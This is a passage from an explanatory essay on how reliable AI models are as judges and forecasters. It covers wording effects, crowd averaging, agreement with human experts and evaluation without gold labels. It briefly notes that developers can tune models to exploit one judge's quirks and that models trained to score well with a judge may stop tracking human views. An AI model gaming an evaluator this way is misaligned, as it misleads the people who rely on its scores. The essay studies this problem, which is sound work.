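In its main example, which is hypothetical, someone asks whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030, and one model gives a probability of about 65%. A tester repeats the question and finds that the word "achievable" raises estimates by about 12 percentage points, that one model gives about 45% when it answers as a policy analyst, and that four answers above 90% assume an aggressive rollout of a climate law. After correcting for these effects, the tester settles on 55 to 65%, knowing that the answers spanned 50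 percentage points. At the prices of the time, 400 short answers from one model cost between about $0.11 and $4.

Gooen had built a simple version that plots how strongly each of several models agrees with a statement, but not the full method. His institute moved into maintenance mode in June 2026.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated the same response ten times with the same instructions, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent one. The judges also often gave two responses the same rating when one was better.

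The wording of a question also affects a judge's ratings, and collecting more ratings in the same wording doesn't remove this error. Suppose the choice of wording shifts a judge's average rating with a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual ratings in any one wording have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 ratings in one wording, a standard 95% interval contains the average over all wordings about 72% of the time. With 10,000 ratings, the interval is a tenth as wide but the effect of the wording is just as large, so the interval contains that average only about 10% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that error margins fail in this way, and that a new wording or a different judge can be enough to reverse a ranking of models. Developers can also exploit this error by tuning a model to the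 quirks of one judge.

Averaging over wordings and models reduces this random variation, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that the gain in accuracy depends on the forecasters' errors being only weakly correlated. It cites an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people on 31 questions. The researchers could check that averaging had worked because those questions were eventually settled.

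When a question is never clearly settled, nobody can check the answers against the truth. The spread of answers across models and wordings shows how much they depend on things that shouldn't matter, but it doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every model has read the same flattering press coverage of a research programme, they may all rate it 8 out of 10 in every wording. *Opinion Fuzzing* acknowledges that the method can produce a narrow range of answers around a wrong one, and that simulated experts may not disagree the way real ones do. A narrow spread is therefore only a weak reason to trust an answer, though a wide one is a good reason to distrust it.

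### How well AI judges agree with people

Several groups have compared AI judges with people on questions that have no official answer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested about a dozen designs on difficult conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy. The judges rated whether an answer hid confusion, avoided unwelcome conclusions or merely repeated common wisdom. The best design used a debate, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.595 with human ratings after calibration on three examples. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the judge and the people would rank two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 71% of the time.

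The post compares this with a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two panels reviewed the same papers. It gives the panels' correlation as 5.8, which is impossible and probably a typo for 0.58. The AI judge may therefore agree with people about as well as expert panels agree with each other, though on different material. But 0.595 is the best of a dozen results, so luck probably raised it. The post also warns that the agreement may not last if developers train models to score well with the judge.

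The Unjournal found similar agreement on research. In preliminary results for 55 papers, ratings by GPT-5.2 Pro correlated with those of human experts at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the quality being rated. A model could find the same faults in a paper as the experts and still rate it differently. Experts put a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro put it at the 87th, although it had apparently found 88% of the experts' main criticisms. A language model calculated that share, and its matching was too generous. For another paper, it counted two criticisms as a 90% match when the experts had found an error in converting units and the AI had objected to the wording of a question.

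The Unjournal doesn't treat its experts' reviews as the truth about a paper's quality, and in many cases there may be no single right rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied what happens when several ratings are defensible. The usual test makes people choose one answer and compares the AI judge with the most common choice. This hides the difference between people who disagree and people who think either answer is reasonable. Suppose 100 people say whether each of two online comments is toxic:

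| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Say "yes" if they must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 38 | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Second comment | 30 | 30 | 40 | 38 |

One in five of the undecided people chooses "yes" for the second comment, so the votes on the two comments are identical. But 70 people think it is reasonable to call the second comment toxic, and only 38 think this of the first. A website that removes a comment when most people think it is reasonable to call it toxic should remove only the second. An AI judge that answers "no" for the first and "yes" for the second would make the right decisions, but the usual test would count its second answer as wrong.

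The researchers had five commercial language models judge toxicity on a standard set of online comments. The judge selected by the usual test performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several right answers. They suggest asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or at least adding "maybe" as an option. Judging toxicity is simpler than judging the value of research, but reviewers of research can also find more than one rating defensible.

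Guerdan and colleagues also cast doubt on prediction-powered inference, which corrects an AI judge's average using a sample of human ratings. If the raters had to choose one answer, the correction moves the average towards their forced choices. For the second comment, it would move the average towards 38%, although most of the raters could have accepted "yes".

With no outcomes to check, a developer may want to rely on an evaluator's record on forecasting questions, but it isn't clear that this record carries over. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared different instructions, averaging the results over about ten models, and found no correlation between accuracy in forecasting and accuracy in judging academic papers. However, the average Brier score varied only from 0.215 to 0.235 across instructions, and such a narrow range could hide a real relationship. When the researchers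 trained a model on one of the study's measures and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. A foundation that wants an AI evaluator to judge research should therefore check it against careful verdicts on research, even if it has an excellent forecasting record.
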